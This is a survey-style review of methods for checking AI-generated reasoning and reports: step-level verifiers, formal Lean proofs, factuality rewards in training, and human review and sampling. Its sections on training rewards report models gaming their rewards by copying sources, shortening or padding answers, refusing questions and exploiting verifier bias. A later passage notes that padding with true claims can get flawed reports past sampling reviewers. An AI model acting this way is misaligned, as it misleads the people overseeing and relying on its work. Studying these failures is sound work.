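The verifier checks the solution once every g steps. When g = 1, it checks every step, and the method is the same as beam search, an older method. When g equals the number of steps in a whole solution, it checks only complete solutions.

A solution with L steps takes about L/g rounds, so the total computation is roughly

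2B₁ × (L/g) × [T(g − 1 + B₂)P_g + αB₂P_v],

where T is the number of tokens per step, P_g and P_v are the numbers of parameters in the model and the verifier, and α depends on the type of verifier. Take a 12-step solution with four alternatives per round. For each partial solution it keeps, the method writes 48 steps and makes 48 checks if g is 1, but writes 24 steps and makes 16 checks if g is 3. Checking less often therefore saves writing as well as checking, because the model produces fewer alternatives.

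This saving didn't reduce accuracy for a model that was good at mathematics. With a small verifier and g = 3, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 88% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. With g = 1, it needed about four times as much computation to reach 87.5%. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B did best there with a check after every step.

Chen and colleagues then adjusted g to the difficulty of each problem, using 250 other problems to find good settings. With 64 attempts per problem, this reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for beam search, and used about half as much computation. But another search method, with the same computation as beam search, reached 89.2%, so the lead over the best alternative was only four or five problems out of 500.

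Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, address the same question with a mathematical model. Their g runs the other way, from 0 for one check per solution to 1 for a check after every step. Finer checks cost more, so a fixed budget C pays for fewer attempts:

N = C / (C_gen + c₀ + c₁g),

where C_gen is the cost of writing a solution and c₀ and c₁ determine the cost of checking it. They conclude that larger budgets and harder problems both favour finer checks. On budgets, Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Krasniqi and colleagues assume that a verifier is always more accurate on smaller units, which the experiments on splitting text into claims give good reason to doubt. Their own results on MATH-500 don't support the conclusion about budgets either:

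| Attempts per problem | Difficulty | One check per solution | A check after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Easy | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| 4 | Hard | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| 32 | Easy | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| 32 | Hard | 55.4% | 63.1% |

Checking whole solutions worked better on easy problems at both budgets, and checking steps worked better on hard ones. The adaptive method did better overall, but its lead on the AIME competition problems was only one problem, with 11 of 30 solved instead of 10.

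Chen and colleagues also found that harder problems within MATH-500 needed more frequent checks. But on AIME, which is harder still, less frequent checks tended to work better at medium and high budgets. All of these experiments used small models and measured how often the search ended with the right answer. Someone reviewing a finished solution also wants to know where the error is, and if a check fails on a three-line stretch, they have to reread those three lines to find it.

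### Checking a summary of the reasoning

Models that reason at length try out ideas, abandon some of them and correct their own mistakes. A wrong line in such a chain of thought does no harm if the model later withdraws it, so a verifier that looks for the first false line can reject a sound argument.

Wu and colleagues' verifier, OPV, checks a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full chain. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, first rewrites the chain as a short solution, usually 5 to 15 steps, without the dead ends. OPV then gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none, and explains its verdict.

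To train OPV, experts labelled about 40,000 summarised solutions, mostly ones on which earlier versions of the verifier had given inconsistent answers across runs. Three experts judged each solution. They ignored flaws that two or three sentences could repair, and an error counted only if at least two experts placed it within a two-step window. In the last stage of training, the verifier got a reward of −1 if it was wrong about whether the solution contained an error. Otherwise the reward was λ^d, where d is the distance in steps between its answer and the experts' and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.5, naming step 4 when the error was in step 3 would earn 0.5.

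The table gives F1 scores in percent for verifiers that were not given a reference solution. For "any error", the verifier only has to detect that a solution contains an error. For "exact step", it also has to identify the step with the error.

| Verifier | OPV-Bench, any error | OPV-Bench, exact step | ProcessBench, any error | ProcessBench, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV | 83.1 | 74.7 | 93.8 | 76.8 |
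| The same model before training | 75.5 | 71.1 | 91.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 76.3 | 67.3 | 92.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 64.1 | 94.2 | 80.3 |

OPV is clearly ahead on OPV-Bench, but that benchmark's labels come from the same procedure as its training data. On ProcessBench, an older benchmark with simpler errors, OPV notices errors about as well as much larger models but is slightly worse at locating them.

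Wu and colleagues also used OPV to choose among answers to problems from the 2025 AIME. A single attempt by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 55% of the time. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised accuracy to about 67%, and weighting each attempt by how often OPV approved it gave 73%. The last gain is substantial but required a lot of computation, since OPV checked each attempt 64 times, or 4,096 checks per problem.

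A summary can leave out errors along with the dead ends. The reasoning models' own summaries omitted crucial steps, so Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write new ones. They instructed it to "leave no logical gaps" but also to add nothing that isn't in the original. If the original has a gap, the summariser can't follow both instructions, and if it fills the gap, the verifier approves an argument that the first model never made. For the solution with two sign errors, a summary might go straight from line 2 to −2x = −12, which is a valid step that would leave out both mistakes.

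Summaries can also introduce errors. Of the 50 flagged solutions that the experts read, two were correct but had summaries with gaps in the logic.

A repaired proof is enough for a reader who only needs a sound one, but anyone who wants to know how reliably a model reasons needs the model's original text checked, and should at least compare the summary with it.

### Recording what each step relies on

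A verifier that looks only for the first error treats everything after it as unreliable. Suppose the solution with one error had a line 6: "From line 2, x − 3 = 3." This line relies only on line 2, so the mistake in line 3 doesn't affect it. The line leads directly to x = 6, but a verifier that stopped at line 3 would never reach it.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore record the premises of every step. They define these as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, so that removing any one of them would make the step impossible to verify. Their procedure has three stages:

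1. For each step, a model lists the earlier steps that it relies on.
2. The verifier checks the step's calculations by themselves, and its logic against the premises alone.
3. A program follows the links between steps and labels a valid step an "accumulation error" if it rests on a wrong one.

In the extended solution, line 3 is an error in its own right, lines 4 and 5 are accumulation errors, and lines 1, 2 and 6 are correct. An editor can see that only line 3 needs a new idea and that lines 4 and 5 need recalculating.

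In school-level problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises, and 86% of the steps it listed as premises were correct. In competition problems, the figures were 90% and 69%. Missing a premise is worse than listing an extra one, because it can make a valid step seem unjustified, while an extra premise only gives the verifier more to read. Asking about one pair of steps at a time did worse than asking for all of a step's premises at once, and would take 190 questions for a 20-step solution.

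Giving the verifier only a step's premises, rather than the whole solution so far, improved its accuracy at identifying errors by 6 to 16 percentage points. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gain to removing irrelevant text, which can distract a model. The solutions came from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and current verifiers may be harder to distract.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a similar graph to decide which parts of an answer to keep. In an ideal graph, every supported claim descends from known facts and no unsupported claim does. Nobody has such a graph for a new answer, so a GPT model draws an approximate one. The method then filters out doubtful claims so that the remaining ones still follow from one another. If it removed line 3 of the derivation, it would have to remove lines 4 and 5 too. It sets the cut-off for filtering by conformal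 prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that there may be more than one correct graph. For example, the answer x = 6 follows from line 6, but it also follows from −2x = −12. If a graph records only one of these routes, the answer will seem to depend on it, and the filter could delete a well-supported conclusion because that route failed. Recording both as alternatives requires a hypergraph, in which a link can connect more than two claims.

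Both papers assume that a claim that follows from some information still follows after further correct information arrives. This is true of mathematical proofs but often false of reports. For example, the misleading inference in the bridge report no longer follows once the reader learns about the collision.

### Proofs that a program checks

A formal proof goes further than any of these methods. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Mathematicians have produced formal proofs of results including the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem.

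In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the rules of logic determine what counts as a step, so there is no need to split the text at blank lines. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, and it would reject line 3 of the derivation.

A sign error also led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts by an AI model. They were among 722 it had posted the day before, on 6 October 2026, reporting progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Those two papers' results would have been unsupported even if every step in them had been valid, and a reviewer who took the construction for granted could have checked either paper line by line without finding the mistake.

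The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Lean blog Xena, notes that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. It also warns that Lean code written by an AI model needs further tests before anyone relies on it. By mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically on the manuscripts.

They soon became important for a much larger proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that apart from some well-understood "trivial" zeros, the zeta function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers.

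Reading the proof at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. Yet a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors.
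3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Programs can largely handle the last three, but the first requires people who understand both Lean and number theory. If somebody had defined the zeta function so that it was never zero, the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Forgetting to exclude the trivial zeros would instead make the statement false.

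In this case, the statement was written well before the proof existed, and other experts had vetted it carefully, which made it much harder for anyone to adjust it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that included the statement. For the third test, the community put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

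The logs in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, show that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check is necessary because an extra axiom could assume the result. One independent checker, nanoda, checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

The checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people discovered several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Using several independently written checkers helps because they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, including Breitner's own, also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

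People checking a formal proof have to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, which are tiny compared with 17 million lines. But most reasoning isn't in Lean, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that translating ordinary text into it is difficult. Without a translation, people or models still have to judge the steps in ordinary language, perhaps with two models debating a single disputed step. A translation also can't establish facts about the world. Lean could confirm that a girder of a given strength will carry a given load, but an engineer would still have to measure the girder's strength.

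## Which unit to reward in training

A false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. When the same verdict is used as a training reward, it affects what the model writes afterwards, because training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, regardless of how they got the score. A model rewarded only for true claims isn't penalized for putting them in a misleading order or leaving out an urgent problem, such as a crack that needs immediate repair.

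Most of the experiments here use a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a verifier scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

### A detailed answer and a vague one

Suppose one answer makes 20 claims, of which 18 are correct, and a vaguer one makes 5, all correct. Here is what several rewards give them, with C for the number of correct claims and n for the number of all claims:

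| Reward | 18 of 20 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct claims, C/n | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1@K with K = 20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Smoothed share, C/(n + 1) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Smoothed share plus 0.1 × log(1 + C) | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| C minus 0.5 for every claim | 8 | 2.5 |
| 1 if no claim is wrong, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding the plain share of correct claims favours the vague answer, although that answer contains 13 fewer correct claims. An all-or-nothing reward favours it even more strongly. Adding a recall term or a term that rewards detail reverses the order. The fixed penalty per claim comes from *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which uses it to discourage large numbers of doubtful claims.

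The rewards also differ in whether they favor adding a claim that is 80% likely to be correct. With a deduction of 0.5 per claim, adding it raises the reward by 0.3 on average. Under the plain share of correct claims, adding it lowers the expected score of any answer that is already more than 80% correct. Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding it always cuts the chance of earning the reward by a fifth, so the safest answer is "I don't know".

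### Feedback on parts of an answer

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared rewards for parts of a text with rewards for the whole. In one experiment, an automatic detector scored how toxic GPT-2's text was. The worst score among four continuations averaged 0.192 before training. Training reduced this average to 0.130 when the reward was based on a single score for the whole text, and to 0.081 when it was based on the change in score after each sentence.

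In a second experiment, annotators marked errors in answers to ambiguous questions. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, so the researchers used a different unit for each kind of error: part of a sentence for irrelevance, the sentence for false statements, and the whole answer for missing information. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking four whole answers. People preferred the model trained on the marked errors to one trained on the rankings in 30.5% of cases, and preferred the latter in 24.5%.

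Each reward limited how much training on the others degraded the answers. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and copied heavily from the source passages. Without the factuality reward, the share of sentences that the reward model classified as correct fell from 83% to 64%.

### Rewarding correct claims

Later work replaced the annotators with automatic claim checkers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with a fast version of VeriScore. Their full reward is

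C/(n + 1) + λ log(1 + C) + μR,

where R is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ determine how much detail and relevance count. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
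| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and a little detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant here. It didn't make them less detailed, perhaps because the smoothed share already slightly rewards additional claims. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of the model called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely solved this, and the researchers' main model uses it without the detail term.

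The model's answers did get shorter in an earlier stage, when it learned to imitate the most precise of ten answers to each prompt. Precision rose by 11 points, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave each answer a single verdict. Their verifier reads the whole answer beside retrieved documents and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a VeriScore reward that appears to have had no relevance term. The results for Qwen3-8B are in percent:

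| Reward | False claims in biographies | False claims on other subjects | Score on AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Claim by claim | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Whole answer | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The whole-answer reward did better on biographies and equally well on other subjects, but the larger difference was in helpfulness. Biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The model learned to decline 55% of short questions from one dataset.

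The result depends on the form of the reward as well as the unit. When the same verifier rated whole answers from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward also made answers less helpful. Only a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer worked well, and it needed a sufficiently strong KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its original behaviour. With a weak penalty, the model avoided errors by writing very short answers.

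Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, saw much worse side effects from an all-or-nothing reward, which they gave only if every factual sentence in an answer had support. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with no unsupported sentences rose from 21% to 41%, but a score for covering the required points fell from 0.46 to 0.33. The model's win rate in creative writing, which it hadn't been trained on, fell from 21% to 11%.

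One reason for the conflict may be that requiring support is stricter than looking for contradictions. Another is that Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any ability test fell by more than 10%, so their method partly guaranteed that the model would keep its skills.

### Paying for what the answer should contain

Wang and colleagues then added a rubric for each question to the reward. Their best compromise weighted having no unsupported sentence at 0.5, covering the rubric at 0.4 and relevance at 0.1. With these weights, 27% of Qwen3-4B's answers had no unsupported sentence, rubric coverage rose to 0.50, and the creative-writing win rate rose to 29%. Rewarding only the rubric raised coverage further, to 0.55, but only 10% of answers had no unsupported sentence.

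Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, also found that a reward for coverage alone led to long, padded answers with more factual errors. After a Qwen model was trained this way on medical questions, its answers won only 10.6% of comparisons with its answers from before the training. The researchers then combined coverage with precision in an F-score. A sentence counted towards precision only if it was correct and necessary. To judge necessity, they gave each rubric point one unit of credit and divided it among the sentences that addressed it, so four sentences making the same point got a quarter each. With this reward, the win rate rose to 68.0%, coverage stayed similar, and the answers were 2.6 times shorter than with the coverage reward.

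### Mistakes by the verifier

Every mistake in splitting an answer into claims or checking them affects a claim-level reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that two runs of VeriScore on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. In a human audit, among claims on which both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many answers, but a search tool that regularly fails to confirm obscure facts trains the model to leave them out. *FARCA* (2026) tries to limit such effects by giving less weight to less reliable verdicts.

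Verifier errors can do more damage under an all-or-nothing rule, where one rejected claim means no reward. If a verifier checks claims separately and wrongly rejects 3% of correct ones, with independent errors, 46% of flawless 20-claim answers get no reward, compared with 14% of flawless 5-claim answers. Training would therefore favor shorter answers even if the model never made an error. Checking the whole answer at once for contradictions avoids accumulating these separate mistakes, but the verifier can miss errors in a long text.

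The same paper also casts doubt on how well the published gains hold up. It retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five factuality methods, including the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues but not the whole-answer reward. Apart from one method that mostly gave one-word answers, only the method by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues produced a significant gain, which was 0.017 in F1@K on biographies after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. The rerun used only about a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence against the full method. It did confirm a loophole in the reward, which rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

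### Which part earned the reward

Splitting an answer into claims doesn't guarantee that training will treat the claims differently. If the verdicts are averaged into one reward, GRPO applies the same update to every token in the answer. When the detailed answer is in the same group as the vague one, its score of 0.90 is below the group's average, so its 18 correct claims become less probable along with the two wrong ones. Working out which part of a text deserves the reward is called credit assignment.

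*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied answers based on retrieved passages, starting with a reward equal to the share of sentences that the passages supported. A model can raise this share by copying. After training, Qwen3.5-9B's answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the copied share of the text rose from 39% to 73%. The reward rose from 87 to 99, while the score on a test of whether the answers contained the expected facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals rose from 6% to 15%. A penalty on copying led the model to decline 65% of questions.

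In the same study, among the sentences GRPO affected, it raised the probability of 76% of the supported ones that the model had written itself, 72% of the copied ones and 59% of the empty ones, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Training on whole-answer scores therefore favored good sentences only slightly more than copied ones.

Their remedy rewards a sentence only if the model didn't copy it, the passages support it, and the question alone doesn't. It then compares the sentence with all the sentences in the group's answers. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the median number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators found 25% of one trained model's sentences unsupported, down from 33%.

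Both changes mattered. A sentence-level reward without the tests for copying and emptiness still increased copying on every model and dataset. Keeping the tests but making only one update per answer gave one model a higher error rate on four of five datasets. However, the method doesn't reward refusals, so the models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

### Rewards for long reports

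Credit assignment gets harder as a text grows. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, show that if a report's reward is the sum of its paragraphs' rewards, the update for paragraph t depends on

rₜ + (the rewards of all the other paragraphs),

where rₜ is that paragraph's own reward. In a ten-paragraph report whose paragraphs vary independently and equally, nine tenths of the variance behind each update comes from the other paragraphs.

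One method has the model write eight versions of one paragraph after the same opening text and compares only those versions. On Qwen3-32B, it raised the overall benchmark score from 35.85 to 38.84, a larger gain than a whole-document reward produced with the same algorithm and training budget. Sampling more candidates while keeping the whole-document reward didn't close the gap.

This reward measures fit with the outline, coherence with the earlier text and relevance, but not truth. A paragraph's reward also doesn't depend on the paragraphs that follow it. If paragraph 2 gives a plausible but wrong date for the bridge's closure and paragraph 7 bases an argument on that date, the flaw in paragraph 7 doesn't lower paragraph 2's reward.

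To reward truth, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores each claim in a research report by whether its citations are relevant and support it, then averages the scores. A factual claim that lacks a citation it needs gets 0, but a transition or summary that needs no citation gets 1. A model could therefore raise this part of its reward by adding transitions, unless another part penalises them.

*Thomson* (2026) describes a training system that uses several units for the same report. It extracts the claims once, checks each against the sources cited in its paragraph, and also accepts claims that follow from those already verified. For a separate reward, the system reads every sentence in the context of the full report and labels it by whether removing it would change the advice. That would penalise empty transitions. The system judges style once, for the whole report.

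## What people can check in a long report

Automatic verifiers can score thousands of answers during training, but a person usually has to decide whether to rely on a finished report, and people check slowly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Each person checked about 25 sentences an hour, so a 200-sentence report would take one person about eight hours. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checked a data-driven article and reached about six verdicts each in 24 minutes, although they were free to decide how much to check.

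### Rating a summary or judging its clauses

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested how the unit affects human judgement. Its survey of 162 papers on long summaries found that 73% had no human evaluation of such summaries, and most of the others had people judge each summary as a whole.

The researchers then compared two ways of judging the same 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In the first, three people rated how faithful each whole summary was to its source. In the second, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and three people judged whether each piece, usually a clause, was faithful. Each person's score for a summary was the share of pieces they judged faithful. The table shows how much people's scores for the same summary differed, as an average standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

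| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order. The spread is smaller partly because averaging many yes-or-no verdicts cancels out some disagreements, while a single rating also depends on how harshly a person uses the scale. The whole-summary ratings for the stories also came from an earlier study with different annotators.

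Judging a random half of the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries as judging all of them. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.89. At 0.89, about 94% of pairs of summaries are in the same order. But the spread between annotators grew by 30% to 40%, and Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may miss problems in summaries with few errors.

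In the same study, highlighting the source passages most relevant to each clause sped up the first few verdicts, but over the whole task people were no faster or more accurate than without highlights (92% against 93%). Most annotators said they had to read the entire source anyway.

### Agreeing and being wrong

If three people checked the bridge report clause by clause, they would all approve every clause and their scores would agree perfectly, but none of them would record the misleading order or the missing crack rating.

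Reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting strengthens whichever answer is more common, so once people miss a target more than half the time, adding voters makes a miss more likely.

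Images of cells are a loose analogy for claims, but false claims in a good report can be much rarer than one in ten. The researchers also found a partial remedy. On a platform where annotators got feedback on some images, raising the share of cancerous cells in those images from 20% to 50% reduced misses in the rest. A manager could similarly add known errors to the material reviewers check, which would also show how many of them the reviewers catch. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and a similar share of omissions.

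### Experts as judges of disputes

In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues tested specialists on research reports in their own fields. They recruited doctoral students who had published in areas such as public health and control theory. AI systems wrote reports on questions the students had posed, and each student chose the three they felt most confident checking.

A quarter of the sentences they judged were hidden tests with known answers, and most of these contained a planted error. In one, the researchers had swapped two citations so that each paper got credit for the other's finding. In another, they had changed a figure from one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.

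The experts got 60.8% of the hidden tests right, although their full pay depended on passing them. Since 120 of the 143 tests contained planted errors, rejecting every sentence would have scored 84%. The experts must have accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

Three more rounds followed, each with a stronger AI verifier. Whenever the verifier disagreed with the current verdict on a sentence, it submitted its own verdict with evidence and reasons, and the expert decided which case was stronger. This process is simpler than a formal debate between models because the verifier makes its case only once.

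| Round | Hidden tests right | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First round of disputes | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second round | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third round | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The verifier alone was right on about 73% of the tests in the first round of disputes, so the experts did better with its help than either had done alone. When an expert had been right and the verifier was wrong, the expert deferred to the verifier in only about one case in six. But on the 11% of tests where both had been wrong, no expert reached the right answer.

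Judging a dispute is probably easier than checking a claim from scratch because the verifier has already found much of the evidence. Some of the improvement may come from rechecking the same sentences, since no comparison group rechecked them without AI. The experts didn't need to settle every dispute. In a simulation that included only a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, accuracy still reached 89.5%.

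Huang and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit to avoid errors from splitting text into smaller claims. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. Their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, reads the entire report for context. It then searches for documents, summarises them and generates follow-up questions about details the summaries left out.

The cheaper version checks related sentences together, so that they share context and evidence. For a report of 200 sentences, using groups of five would cut the cost from about $232 to about $60 and lower accuracy by five to six points. Groups of ten would cost about $42 and lower accuracy by seven points. The test may favour DeepFact-Eval, because many of the disputes that shaped the benchmark's labels came from it.

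### Whether to show the AI's verdict

The experts in *DeepFact* saw the AI's verdict and were rarely misled by it, but Jain and colleagues found that showing people an AI's verdict can backfire. On their 1,918 sentences, individual people were right 75.1% of the time and an AI verifier was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers ran the verifier 50 times per sentence and measured how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest agreement, the verifier was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time.

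Giving those 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the AI's search results and source quotations, but not its verdict. Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The evidence alone also stopped helping as people gained practice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem with another form of assistance. The assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but made no significant difference on questions the AI had got wrong.

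The difference from *DeepFact* may come from who did the checking and how. *DeepFact*'s experts knew the subject, had been warned that the AI made mistakes, and had recorded their own verdicts before seeing any from an AI. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance on it. Reviewers' confidence is also not a reliable measure of how well such tools work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people found errors faster and felt more confident with a redesigned display of an AI agent's work, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

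### What a random sample can show

A reviewer who can't check everything may pick claims at random. If a report has n claims, f of them false, and the reviewer checks b, the chance of missing every false claim is

q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n. For a report with 200 claims, this gives:

| Claims checked | Chance of missing all of four false claims | Chance of missing a single fatal error |
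|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 90% |
| 50 | 31% | 75% |
| 100 | 6% | 50% |
| 190 | under 0.1% | 5% |

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how far a reviewer should trust a report that passes. If a share p of reports are free of errors and the others each contain f false claims, the chance that a report with no errors in the sample is free of them altogether is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

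Suppose half of all 200-claim reports have no errors and the other half contain four false claims each. If a reader checks 20 claims at random and finds no errors, the chance that the report has none rises from 50% to only 60%. To raise it to 90%, the reader would have to check 84 claims and find them all correct.

A fixed number of checks also catches fewer flawed reports as reports get longer. If a report has two false claims and a reviewer checks five claims, the report passes 22% of the time if it has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. A writer could therefore get more flawed reports through by adding true claims. Bańka and Chudziak recommend increasing the number of checks with length or limiting the length. They assume in their model that the reviewer never misjudges a claim, so real reviewers would miss more.

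Random samples are much better for estimating how often a model makes mistakes. Checking 20 claims in each of 50 reports gives 1,000 verdicts, enough to measure an error rate of 2% to within about one percentage point if errors don't cluster too strongly. Small samples give little information even for this purpose. If k checks find no errors, the rule that *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI drafts gives 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Twenty clean checks therefore rule out only rates above 14%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

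### Checking important and doubtful claims first

A reviewer looking for a fatal error should concentrate on the claims that could contain one. Huang and colleagues selected sentences for their experts by importance and risk. Importance runs from 1, for an irrelevant claim, to 5, for a claim whose removal would break the report's main argument. An automatic checker assigns the risk.

In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. A sample of 20 would contain 8, 7, 4 and 1 claims from levels 5, 4, 3 and 2. Within each level, the chance of drawing a claim is proportional to its weight, which is above 1 if the checker doubts the claim and 1 otherwise.

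If the fatal error is one of 16 claims at level 5, checking eight of them at random has a 50% chance of finding it, compared with 10% for checking 20 random claims from the whole report. The risk weights improve the odds further if the checker rates the false claim as doubtful, but reduce them if it doesn't.

A sample chosen this way doesn't directly give the report's error rate. Apart from the planted errors, 27% of the test sentences in *DeepFact* were unsupported, but the share across the full reports was probably lower because the researchers deliberately chose risky sentences. A reviewer who wants both to find errors and to estimate the error rate can set aside a few checks for randomly chosen claims and estimate the rate from those alone.

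### Comparing several drafts

Another way to find doubtful claims is to have a model write the same report several times and see where the drafts differ. *VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on banking, law and consulting tasks, comparing ten drafts per task on 1,692 points that the grading criteria required.

The drafts disagreed on 775 points. At least one draft was right on 74% of these, but the most common answer was right on only 47%, so a majority vote would often choose the wrong answer. All ten drafts agreed on the other 917 points, yet 34% of the agreed values were wrong. Agreement included cases where every draft left out a required item, so some of these errors were probably omissions.

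By these figures, the most common answer was wrong on about 410 disputed points, and all ten drafts were wrong on about 310 agreed points. A reviewer who took the majority answers and checked only the disputed points would leave more than 40% of the errors unexamined.

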